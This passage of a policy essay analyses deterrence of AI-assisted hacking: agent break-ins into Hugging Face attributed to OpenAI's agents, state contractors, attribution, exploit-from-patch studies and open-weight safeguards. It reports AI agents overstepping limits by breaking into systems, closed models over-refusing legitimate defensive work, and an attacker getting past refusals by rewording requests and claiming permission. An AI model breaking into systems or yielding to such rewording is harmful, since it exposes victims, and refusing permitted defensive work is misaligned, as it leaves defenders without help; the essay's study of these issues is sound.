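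Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the break-ins. Even if an agent acts intentionally, he thinks prosecutors would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company. Above the Law, a legal news site, disagrees, arguing that the law requires intention rather than malice and that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. But this shows only that the models had something like an intention. Prosecutors need a defendant they can put on trial, and they would still have to show why the model's aim should count as the defendant's.

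An August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly answers this. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users even though Amazon had told it to stay away. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court decided that under the hacking law a person does the accessing, not the agent, and rejected an order that would have kept the agent off the site. It is still hard to work out which person that is. Because the case was a civil dispute about shopping, it gives little guidance on what a jury would need to believe about a hacker's state of mind.

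An older case suggests that an accident is not always a defence. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread out of control and shut down parts of the early internet, and a court convicted him under the same law. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. A user who asks an agent to summarise a company's finances did not set out to do that, even if the user later learns that the agent stole a password to produce the summary.

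Most criminals will fall somewhere between these cases. An attacker might tell an agent to find valuable data about a company and avoid asking how. That may work as an excuse once. After the agent reports a break-in, he knows what the instruction leads to, and repeating it looks much more like intention. The man in Addis Ababa kept typing vague orders after his agent had reported successful break-ins. American courts can also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as if he knew it, although proving an offence that requires intention may take more than knowledge.

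Records kept by the agent framework will often decide cases that depend on the attacker's intention. They may show what he asked for, what the agent told him and what he did next. An attacker who runs everything on his own computer can delete these records. His intention is then harder to prove, though prosecutors could still point to what he did with the stolen data.

Congress could remove some of the doubt. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, thinks Congress may need to act because the law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the law to "AI agent operators". Such a law might make people more careful about what they let an agent do, particularly companies and researchers who are easy to find. It would do much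 less to deter criminals who don't expect to be caught, because it would change what happens after an arrest without making arrest more likely.

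## Deterring states and their contractors

A hacker who works for a government has little reason to fear a foreign court while he stays in his own country. His government won't extradite him, especially if it ordered the attack, and the official who gave the order is even safer. If the government denies involvement, foreign prosecutors have to build their case without its help.

Someone who hacks for a state is unlikely to lose his job or his neighbours' respect, as an ordinary criminal might. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that states are the only attackers who can claim a legitimate right to hack, so their employees can regard it as public service. Some states may also direct the criminals they shelter.

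Threatening the hacker is only one way to influence the state behind him. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye described four ways to discourage an attack. A government can threaten punishment, or it can defend its networks so well that attacking them isn't worth the effort. The attacker may also hold back because the damage would spread to his own economy, which Nye called entanglement, or because breaking an accepted norm would harm his country's reputation. Nye thought the effect of each depends on who is attacking and what they intend to do, so a threat may deter sabotage even if it doesn't deter spying.

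### Responses that don't require an arrest

| Response | Who bears the cost | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Named hackers | Where they can safely travel | Little effect on people who stay at home |
| Sanctions | Named people and companies | Their access to foreign banks, suppliers and customers | Little effect if all their business is domestic |
| Seizure of infrastructure | Everyone who uses it | Whether current attacks can continue | The group can rebuild |
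| Public blame | The government | Its reputation, and how alert other targets are | The government can deny everything |
| Retaliation | The government or its hackers | The expected cost of the next attack | It may escalate, or hit the wrong country |

Retaliation also takes people and time. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a claim by the ransomware group Qilin to have stolen files from an American law enforcement agency, which was unlikely to pay a ransom and might well retaliate. Uren thinks the FBI and the US military's hackers would previously have been too busy to respond. In August 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would recruit private companies to attack cybercriminals. These companies would add capacity, but one that broke into the wrong network would create a new diplomatic problem.

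### The charges of March 2025 and an arrest in Milan

In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, all of whom were at large. Eight worked for i-Soon, a private hacking company, and two were officers of China's police ministry. The other two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, allegedly broke into networks for profit and sold what they found.

According to the indictments, i-Soon sometimes hacked on a ministry's orders and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterward. It sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 offices of China's police and state security ministries, and charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. Using such companies hid the government's role. It also meant officials did not choose every victim, and some stolen data that the government didn't want went to other customers.

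Besides bringing charges, the United States offered up to $10 million for information about the i-Soon defendants and up to $2 million each for Yin and Zhou. It also seized i-Soon's main website and servers that Yin and Zhou had used, and placed sanctions on Zhou and his company. Yin had been under sanctions since January for his alleged part in a break-in at the US Treasury. The rewards could make the defendants trust their colleagues less, but a colleague in China who wanted the money would be informing on people who worked for his own government.

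In Becker's model, an indictment adds little to the expected penalty for someone who never leaves China, but it can matter a great deal if they travel abroad. The Record reports that Xu Zewei was in Milan with his wife when Italian police arrested him in July 2025. Italy extradited him to the United States the following April. The Justice Department alleges that the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security directed his hacking, some of which targeted American research on COVID-19. *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (Cluley, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty and insists that the police detained the wrong man. His co-defendant is still at large, according to Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026).

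One arrest shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Prosecutors also have to choose between catching the defendant and deterring others. Keeping an indictment secret makes it easier to arrest a defendant who travels, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. If prosecutors publish the indictment, other contractors may refuse the work, but the defendant will also know to stay at home. Losing the chance to travel would matter most to young specialists who hope to study or work abroad.

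The best evidence that criminal charges can influence a government comes from a 2015 agreement between the United States and China. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015 over the theft of trade secrets. That September, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal such secrets to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye later reported far fewer Chinese break-ins. But the decline had started in mid-2014, when China was also reorganising its army, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The pressure may have helped for a while, but it concerned a kind of spying that both governments were willing to call illegitimate.

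### Eight years of QTFY

QTFY is a group of hackers employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company in Nanjing. Its customers include China's Ministry of State Security and the army. Some of the group's members used to serve in the Chinese army and use their old contacts to win contracts. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from US law enforcement, intelligence and military agencies, lists a sample of the group's activity from May 2018 to June 2026.

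Its two best-known products, QScan and QTRouter, worked together. QScan searched the internet for weaknesses in organisations' networks and in devices such as home routers and security cameras. It carried more than 200 exploits, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. QTRouter then sent the attackers' traffic through hijacked devices and commercial services, so that it seemed to come from another country or from near the victim. The group had infected devices in more than 130 countries, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*.

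QTFY often failed. It scanned the Department of Energy in 2018, a children's hospital in 2021, and the US Senate in March 2026 without getting into any of them. Its attempt to hack NASA failed because the agency had patched the software. But in May 2024 the group used a flaw in a security product to steal data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors and universities. That September it used zero-days against three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

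On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the domains, or internet addresses, on which QScan and QTRouter relied. The Hacker News (2026) reports that both products stopped working because those addresses were written into their software. The seizure interrupted scanning and cut customers off from the network that hid them, and it did not require finding or deterring individual hackers.

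Seizing a domain doesn't detain anybody or remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network. QTFY had built at least three systems for controlling hijacked devices and had collected nearly ten years of scanning results. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* names three seized domains, while the official advisory lists many others that the group had used. QTFY also had some experience with rebuilding, having moved parts of its network to a new domain in December 2025.

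Uren's headline is that such networks are worth disrupting, though most of his evidence shows how well they survive disruption. The QTFY seizure was the third American action since December 2023 against a network of hijacked devices used for Chinese state spying. The first network had been running for nearly two years and the second for more than four. After the first action, a sister network more than doubled in size. Uren describes a cycle in which the Americans find a network and disrupt it, and the Chinese rebuild.

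Lumen, the telecoms company that tracked QTFY for about a year before the seizure, gives a stronger reason to keep seizing these networks. It calls the group a "quartermaster" because it supplies several teams of hackers, so closing its network can set back all their campaigns at once. The attackers seem to value these networks. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that hackers tried to stop the FBI during an earlier operation against more than 200,000 hijacked devices.

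How much a seizure achieves depends on how soon the next one comes. If a network runs for T months before investigators close it, and its owners need r months to rebuild, they are out of action for a share of the time equal to

r / (T + r)

As an invented example, suppose a network's owners need six months to rebuild after each seizure. If investigators take four years to close each network, the owners lose 11% of their time. If investigators take only one year, the owners lose 33%. This is why finding networks sooner could matter more than charging their operators. If a capable AI model helped the owners rebuild in one month, and investigators still took four years, the owners would lose only 2% of their time. The official advisory reports that QTFY has spent two years researching AI and adding it to its work, but does not name the models.

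The original public accusation called the Senate, NASA, the Federal Reserve and other agencies victims. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that the Justice Department corrected this two days later, because QTFY had targeted all of them but got into only some. China's foreign ministry had already said that the accusation lacked evidence. Its spokesman also accused the United States of attacking China's national time service and preparing for sabotage, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. The correction left the main allegations unchanged, but an overstatement in the first version makes a denial easier to believe.

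### Whether fear of discovery restrains states

QTFY spent years spying and is not known to have shut down an American hospital or power station. In a ChinaTalk conversation with Joshua Saxe, host Jordan Schneider offered a general explanation for such restraint. He argued that the United States and China have a strong incentive not to shut off each other's power, hospitals or water, because the victim might find out who did it and the consequences would be severe. If those consequences could include war, even a small chance of discovery might be enough to deter an attack.

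The argument doesn't apply to espionage. Governments regularly discover foreign spies in their networks, and the usual consequences are embarrassment, expelled intruders and perhaps an indictment. QTFY continued for eight years while the United States charged other Chinese hackers and closed other networks. Accused governments also know that their accusers spy. A state that expects to gain military or political secrets can easily accept these consequences.

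Schneider's argument is strongest for deliberate sabotage between major powers in peacetime. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which used the first of the three networks, broke into American infrastructure for what Uren calls potential sabotage. A state that breaks in and then waits may fear the consequences of causing damage, but it may also be saving its access for a war, since an attack would reveal the intrusion and let the victim repair the system. So the absence of sabotage doesn't show how much of the restraint comes from fear.

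Economic entanglement gives China a further reason for restraint, since a long disruption of American ports or banks would hurt Chinese exporters. A state with little trade to lose lacks that reason, and one already in conflict with the United States may have neither. Uren mentions recent Iranian attacks on American water utilities.

Schneider limited his claim to attackers who have working command and control and who need a nation state's resources or a nine-figure budget to mount an attack. Open-weight models weaken the second condition because they make some attacks cheap. The use of contractors weakens the first, because a company like i-Soon, which hacks first and looks for a buyer afterwards, can leave a hospital's systems open to other intruders without any official having weighed the risk.

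Fear of discovery can't prevent damage that nobody decided to cause. Schneider asked about a model that an intelligence agency trains for spying but that goes further than intended and disrupts global shipping. Saxe thought this was possible but worried much more about deliberate harm. Something similar happened without AI in 2017, when Russian military hackers released the malware NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread worldwide and crippled several companies, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

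The argument mostly fails in war. Saxe did not expect the two countries to start destroying each other's infrastructure in peacetime, so he called Schneider's version something of a straw man. But he pointed out that countries use their weapons once they are fighting, and that hacking agents are a new kind of weapon. An enemy already firing missiles has little reason to hide that it switched off the power. It may still hold back because it fears a stronger response, wants to keep neutral countries on its side, or needs the power system intact after an invasion.

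Saxe and Schneider also discussed whether such weapons could make a war more likely. A government that retrained an open-weight model for attack could not test it fully against a real opponent, and the careers and budgets of the officials who built the weapon would depend on its success. Schneider worried that one of them would persuade a leader who already wanted a war that he could win by pressing a button. Doubt that the weapon would work might deter that leader, but better attribution would not, because he would not be hoping to stay anonymous.

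### A state that uses the same model as criminals

Suppose an attack shuts down several hospitals, and investigators establish that the attacker used a particular open-weight model. Thousands of criminals use the same model. A hostile state's intelligence service also uses it, adding nothing of its own that investigators could recognise, and the state says that criminals must have carried out the attack.

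The model is then almost useless as a clue. But states hid among criminals before they had such models. QTFY exploited well-known flaws in Microsoft Exchange and in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, as many other attackers did. It also hid behind ordinary people's routers. Investigators still found clues that did not depend on the attackers' choice of tools. They traced the attempt on NASA to addresses and email accounts in China, according to The Record, and identified government users of QTRouter in four parts of the country.

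But investigators had been looking at QTFY's infrastructure since 2018. Years of work may be enough for a seizure or an indictment, but a government whose hospital systems are down may want to respond within days. A public model could help an attacking state most in that early period, when there are many suspects and the intelligence is incomplete.

Governments can respond to an attack without being certain who carried it out, because they can act on intelligence and need not prove their case to a jury. Nye observed that the attacking government knows what it did but can't be sure how much its victim has learned. That uncertainty can deter the attacker even if the victim could never present its evidence in court.

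Deniability protects an attacker more when the victim needs other people's support to respond. Allies asked to join sanctions, and voters asked to accept the risk of a conflict, may want evidence that an intelligence service refuses to publish. But anonymity is much less useful to an attacker who wants to force a concession, because the victim has to know whom to concede to.

### Blaming the wrong state

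The confidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the suspected state is responsible, B the benefit of responding if it is, and M the harm of responding if it isn't. Responding is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × M, or p > M / (B + M)

If a mistake would do as much harm as a correct response would do good, as might be true of a private diplomatic warning, the government should respond once it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake would do 19 times as much harm as a correct response would do good, as might be true of a retaliatory attack on another country's power grid, it should be more than 95% sure. Even then, up to one such response in twenty could hit an innocent state. The calculation assumes the government must act now or never, but in practice it can often wait for better evidence.

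Mistakes of this kind have nearly had consequences. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. The United States eventually charged Russian military officers.

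The teenagers' attack resembled an Iraqi one by accident, but the Olympic hackers meant to mislead investigators. A cheap and capable public model could make both kinds of confusion more common. More amateurs could carry out attacks that look too sophisticated for them, and more groups could stage an attack to try to start a fight between two governments. Nye thought a government needs high confidence in its intelligence partly to avoid being tricked this way.

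A government that retaliates against the wrong state makes a new enemy and leaves the real attacker free to continue. It may also have broken international law. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may take otherwise unlawful measures only against the state that wronged it, and it may be held responsible if it has misjudged the case.

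These dangers are a reason to prefer responses that a government can limit or reverse. It can lift sanctions and withdraw an accusation, though some of the damage will remain. Seizing a server that is attacking hospitals helps whether the person using it is a spy or a thief. A government can also ask the suspected state to stop attacks from its territory without knowing who ordered them. If that state refuses to investigate or arrest anyone, its refusal is a reason for sanctions even without proof that it ordered the attacks. Such requests work poorly when the attacker has rented servers in several countries and nobody yet knows where he is.

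## Protection that does not depend on catching anyone

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail or not worth its cost. Unlike the threat of prison, it can work on somebody who is sure that nobody will catch him. For such a person the expected penalty in Becker's inequality is zero, so he attacks whenever

s × V > C

where s is his chance of success, V is what a success is worth to him and C is the cost of an attempt. Fixing flaws lowers s. Good backups lower V, because a victim who can restore its files has less reason to pay. Keeping capable models away from attackers lowers s or raises C.

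Cheap models make it hard for defences to discourage attackers. A successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's tests. If every attempt costs that much and a success is worth $10,000, an attacker profits on average as long as more than 0.42% of attempts succeed. Few organisations can keep the success rate below that. Defences will therefore often stop an attack without discouraging the attacker, who can try again the next day.

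### The head start

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. In July AISI put that lag at four to seven months. Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to use the time. Anthropic began it in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, to let them search important software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June.

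Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, says that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and repair the flaws the model has found, because finding them is no longer the hard part. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

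Repairs were still far behind in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's count, lists 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported and only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded just 15 more fixes. Some of the findings were of little use. About 1,650 were duplicates, Anthropic withdrew another 419, and the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave the count wider publicity.

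The figure of 217 probably misses some repairs, since a project can fix a flaw without anybody updating Anthropic's records. But even ten times that number would be less than 6% of the findings. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That is mildly reassuring, though attackers may just have had easier ways in.

Fasano and colleagues say the head start ended with the release of GLM-5.3, about five months after Mythos Preview. Five months is a short time to find a flaw, repair it and get every user to install the repair. Verizon found that installation took a median of 43 days. If the lag is four months, a software maker therefore has about 80 days to find and repair a flaw for half of its customers to be safe in time. PHP's developers needed 71 days just to get from the first report of their worst flaw to a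 published patch.

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence in a partnership called the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says "The timeline is not years, it is months" and tells organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in.

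The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but it works whichever model the attacker has and wherever he lives. He can reach a machine that is off the internet only through another machine. A stolen password is much less useful if logging in also requires a code from the owner's phone. Rehearsing a recovery reduces the ransom an attacker can demand, though it doesn't keep him out. Nevada, for example, restored its systems from backups and paid nothing.

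### How a repair can help an attacker

Publishing a fix can put people who have not yet installed it in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. This used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 Mandiant analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit.

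Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 repairs to the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a repair before users receive it, a median of 19 days before in this sample. The model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. The team tested that part of Firefox without the browser's other protections, so the exploits would not have been enough to steal from a real user.

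In October, Epoch AI's researchers went further with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how they gave the model only what was public when each new version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It worked from repairs that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

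| Test | Model | Starting point | Working exploits | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, part of Firefox | Mythos Preview, closed | 18 repairs | 8 | Not given |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Mythos Preview, closed | 21 repairs | 8 | About $2,000 each |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | GLM-5.3, open-weight | 6 versions | 6 | About $1,000 each |
| Ament and colleagues, Chrome | GLM-5.3, open-weight | Similar attempts | None | About $100,000 in total |

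The $1,000 covers one more attack by a team that has already done the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, or at least $16,000 per version. A gang could spread that expense over many attacks, but a teenager couldn't afford it. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October version, which should make the next such attack harder.

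The failure against Chrome suggests that a well-defended program can withstand an open-weight model, at least for now. Ament and colleagues don't consider it strong evidence, because the attack might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model. They expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to be such a model. They also decline to say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

Firefox is close to the best case, since it updates itself and needs only a restart. Microsoft's service for managing updates usually takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and the computers don't have to restart until day 11. Real attackers already move faster than that. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in the program Marimo less than ten hours after disclosure.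 It doesn't say whether they had help from AI.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix secret until it is ready to ship, as PHP's developers did, and then shipping it quickly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may not be fast enough against an attacker who needs two days. Secrecy also has limits, because Mythos Preview worked out the Windows flaws without source code, by comparing the finished programs.

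This makes Glasswing's shortage of repairs harder to judge. Thousands of quick repairs would have protected everyone who installs updates promptly, but they would also have given attackers thousands of clues to the flaws in everyone else's systems. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to have fewer flaws, by rewriting critical parts in programming languages that rule out common memory errors and adding protections that block a whole class of exploits. Elze's history of exploit kits supports them, since redesign ended the kits where patching had not, although it took years.

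### Saxe's optimism and the small hospital

Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI had so far been more useful for defence than for attack. A software maker can run every available tool on its code before release, while an attacker has to wait until the product is out. He cited a Google team that had found and fixed thousands of bugs, he thought in Chrome, apparently before anyone could exploit them.

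His other reason is that tens of thousands of AI agents could examine every warning that security software produces. The software has long produced more warnings than people can follow up, and even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people to do it. Hacking agents are not yet very stealthy, so better monitoring should hinder them more than it hinders a careful human intruder. Saxe concludes that defenders would win if everybody used AI as well as possible, but that in practice they will adopt it slowly and with difficulty.

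Murphy and Stone argue that most companies are nowhere near that ideal. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such companies often spend money on security only after an attack. This was reasonable while skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap agents make small companies worth attacking.

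Both arguments can be right about different organisations. Murphy and Stone cite earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when the level is low and defenders when it is high. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share x of them. The number that the attacker knows and the defender has missed is

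N × x × (1 − x)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker has 9 usable ones if both sides find 10%, 25 if both find 50%, 9 if both find 90%, and one if both find 99%. Google may be near the top of that range. But if the attacker's model finds 90% and a company has dealt with only 10%, the attacker has 81 usable flaws.

The software's maker can find flaws for all its customers, but the small company still has to install the patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that this takes time even in well-run companies, because staff often test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many patches require them to shut a system down. A hospital with two IT staff would gain most from software that updates itself and services that the supplier patches. Saxe's case for defence is therefore strongest for organisations whose computers someone else maintains.

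### Keeping closed models from attackers

A developer can also try to keep its strongest model away from attackers by choosing who may use it or by training it to refuse. Glasswing limited who could use the model. In June 2026 the US government went further and used export controls, which normally stop companies from selling sensitive technology abroad. GKToday's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Cybersecurity Risks* describes the decision as a bar on foreign nationals using an Anthropic model. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

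Nineteen days is short compared with a lag of several months, and the order kept the models from foreign defenders as well as foreign criminals. Saxe objects that the government intervened after looking only at what the models could do in tests. Had officials looked at how people were using AI, he says, they would have seen defenders repairing tens of thousands of flaws while attackers mostly tricked employees or exploited flaws that were already known. His figure for repairs is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's, although his covers the whole industry and VulnCheck's covers only one company's findings.

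Refusals are more selective, provided that a model can tell a defender from an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 430 known vulnerabilities and ten models. For each vulnerability, the researchers made three separate requests: explain the flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and build a working exploit. They counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as unsafe. Three security experts rated the demonstrations by how much work they left for an attacker, and those that left a lot also counted as safe.

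Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some unsafe requests and were poor at telling risky demonstrations from harmless ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the unsafe tasks whose results the researchers could check.

Some of the models' mistakes are on requests that people would also disagree about. When Saebo and colleagues compared two experts' ratings of the same demonstration, the experts put it on opposite sides of the line about 18% of the time. The line still matters, because one open model built the full exploit in 15 of 27 tasks without a demonstration and in 26 with the most dangerous kind.

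After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, excessive refusals by AI models hampered the company's investigation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved showing them real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, went through more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

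A determined attacker may have less trouble than an honest defender. The models flagged only a few requests from the man in Addis Ababa, and each time he got past them by making the request sound less aggressive and insisting that he had permission. He used older models, and newer ones may be stricter. Uren concludes that a request by itself doesn't reveal whether the work is legitimate, because security testers and criminals ask for the same things. A developer that checks who its customers are can help defenders without guessing from the wording. This is the better argument for programmes like Glasswing, though they leave out defenders whom nobody has vetted.

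Uren also wrote in June that trying to keep dangerous models from bad people is "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desk at home, and should concentrate on securing computer systems instead.

He is right about any fixed level of ability. Restrictions on Mythos Preview stopped mattering much once people could download GLM-5.3. But they did delay attackers' access to that level of ability, and the two Astra models were still well ahead of every open model in December. As long as closed models stay ahead, restricting each new one delays attackers' access to its abilities by a few months. The delay helps only if defenders repair their systems in the meantime, and by VulnCheck's count, Glasswing's members and the projects they help have been slow to do so.

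### What an open model contains

Once a model is public, its developer can limit misuse only through safeguards built in before release, and refusal training is easy to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. It discusses two sturdier approaches. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or use special training that makes the finished model harder to modify.

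Moonshot left cyberattack content out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This doubled the model's failure rate, but it still scored much higher than its predecessor, which people could already download and which had scored 33%. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks.

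The difference may be smaller for an attacker than it looks. If the failures were due to luck, a second try would raise the success rate from 81% to about 96%, since the chance of failing twice is 0.19 × 0.19. But some failures probably reflect skills that the model lacks, and trying again wouldn't help with those. Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of a score that other companies advertise. Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

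Filtering works better for some subjects than others. In several experiments it greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, though another team found that it did little when applied to an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give attack and defence in cybersecurity as their example. Lambert guesses that a model gets most of its hacking skill from learning to program. If so, deleting every description of an attack would leave most of that skill in place, because developers won't delete the programming material too.

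Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive an opponent with enough data and computing power. They think the realistic aim is to make safeguards burdensome to remove. That could still help a lot. If an attacker had to restore missing skills through large-scale retraining, rather than just switch off refusals, a lone beginner could not afford it by Zhang's cost estimates. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept so much of its ability that attackers would not need to pay for such retraining.

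### Testing before release

Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published, so its developer's last chance to act on a danger is before publication. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that tests of an open model should flag danger at a lower level of ability than tests of a closed one. They also propose that developers consider who might misuse the model, where people will run it and how well society could cope. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai itself.

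Casper and colleagues add that testers should try to modify the model as an attacker would, because the original version's refusals are weak evidence of how modified versions will behave. They also recommend releasing a model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, first giving access only to selected security partners. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay was short, as Axios wrote about the restricted version on 14 August and anyone could download the model by early September.

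CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published it, so the government test could not stop the release. The result still helped defenders learn what they might soon face. A test can prevent a release only if it comes before publication and someone has the power to forbid publication when a model fails. The United States has no such power over Z.ai, which is based in Beijing.

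The usual objection to a national ban is that development would move abroad. Much of it already happens outside the United States, since the open-weight models that did best in AISI's hacking tests were all Chinese. Axios observes that Chinese companies pressed ahead in the summer of 2026 while some American ones slowed their releases over security. This suggests that an American ban on publishing weights would have little effect on the best models criminals can download, though it doesn't prove that a ban makes developers move.

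Banning Americans from using foreign open models would do even less, because criminals would ignore the ban while companies like Hugging Face obeyed it. Uren opposes such a ban for a similar reason. He also cites a report that every few months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to prohibit open-weight models. Those companies have a commercial interest in a prohibition.

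The objection is much weaker against rules that the United States and China both adopt. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so a developer that wanted to avoid both countries' rules would have few places to go. Uren reported in July that the United States was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that China was weighing export limits on open-weight models. He suspected that developers would soon stop releasing very capable ones. They hadn't stopped by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Even a joint ban would not remove the copies people already have.

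### Duties for companies that can't hide

A hidden attacker may not fear the law, but the companies whose products he uses or attacks usually do. They have known addresses and money to lose, and they want to stay in business. In Becker's terms, their chance of being caught is high, so even a moderate penalty can change what they do.

California's case against OpenAI is the most prominent attempt to hold a developer responsible for hacking. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A civil suit can avoid some of the difficulty of proving criminal intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another route, in which the Federal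 Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would treat such break-ins as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

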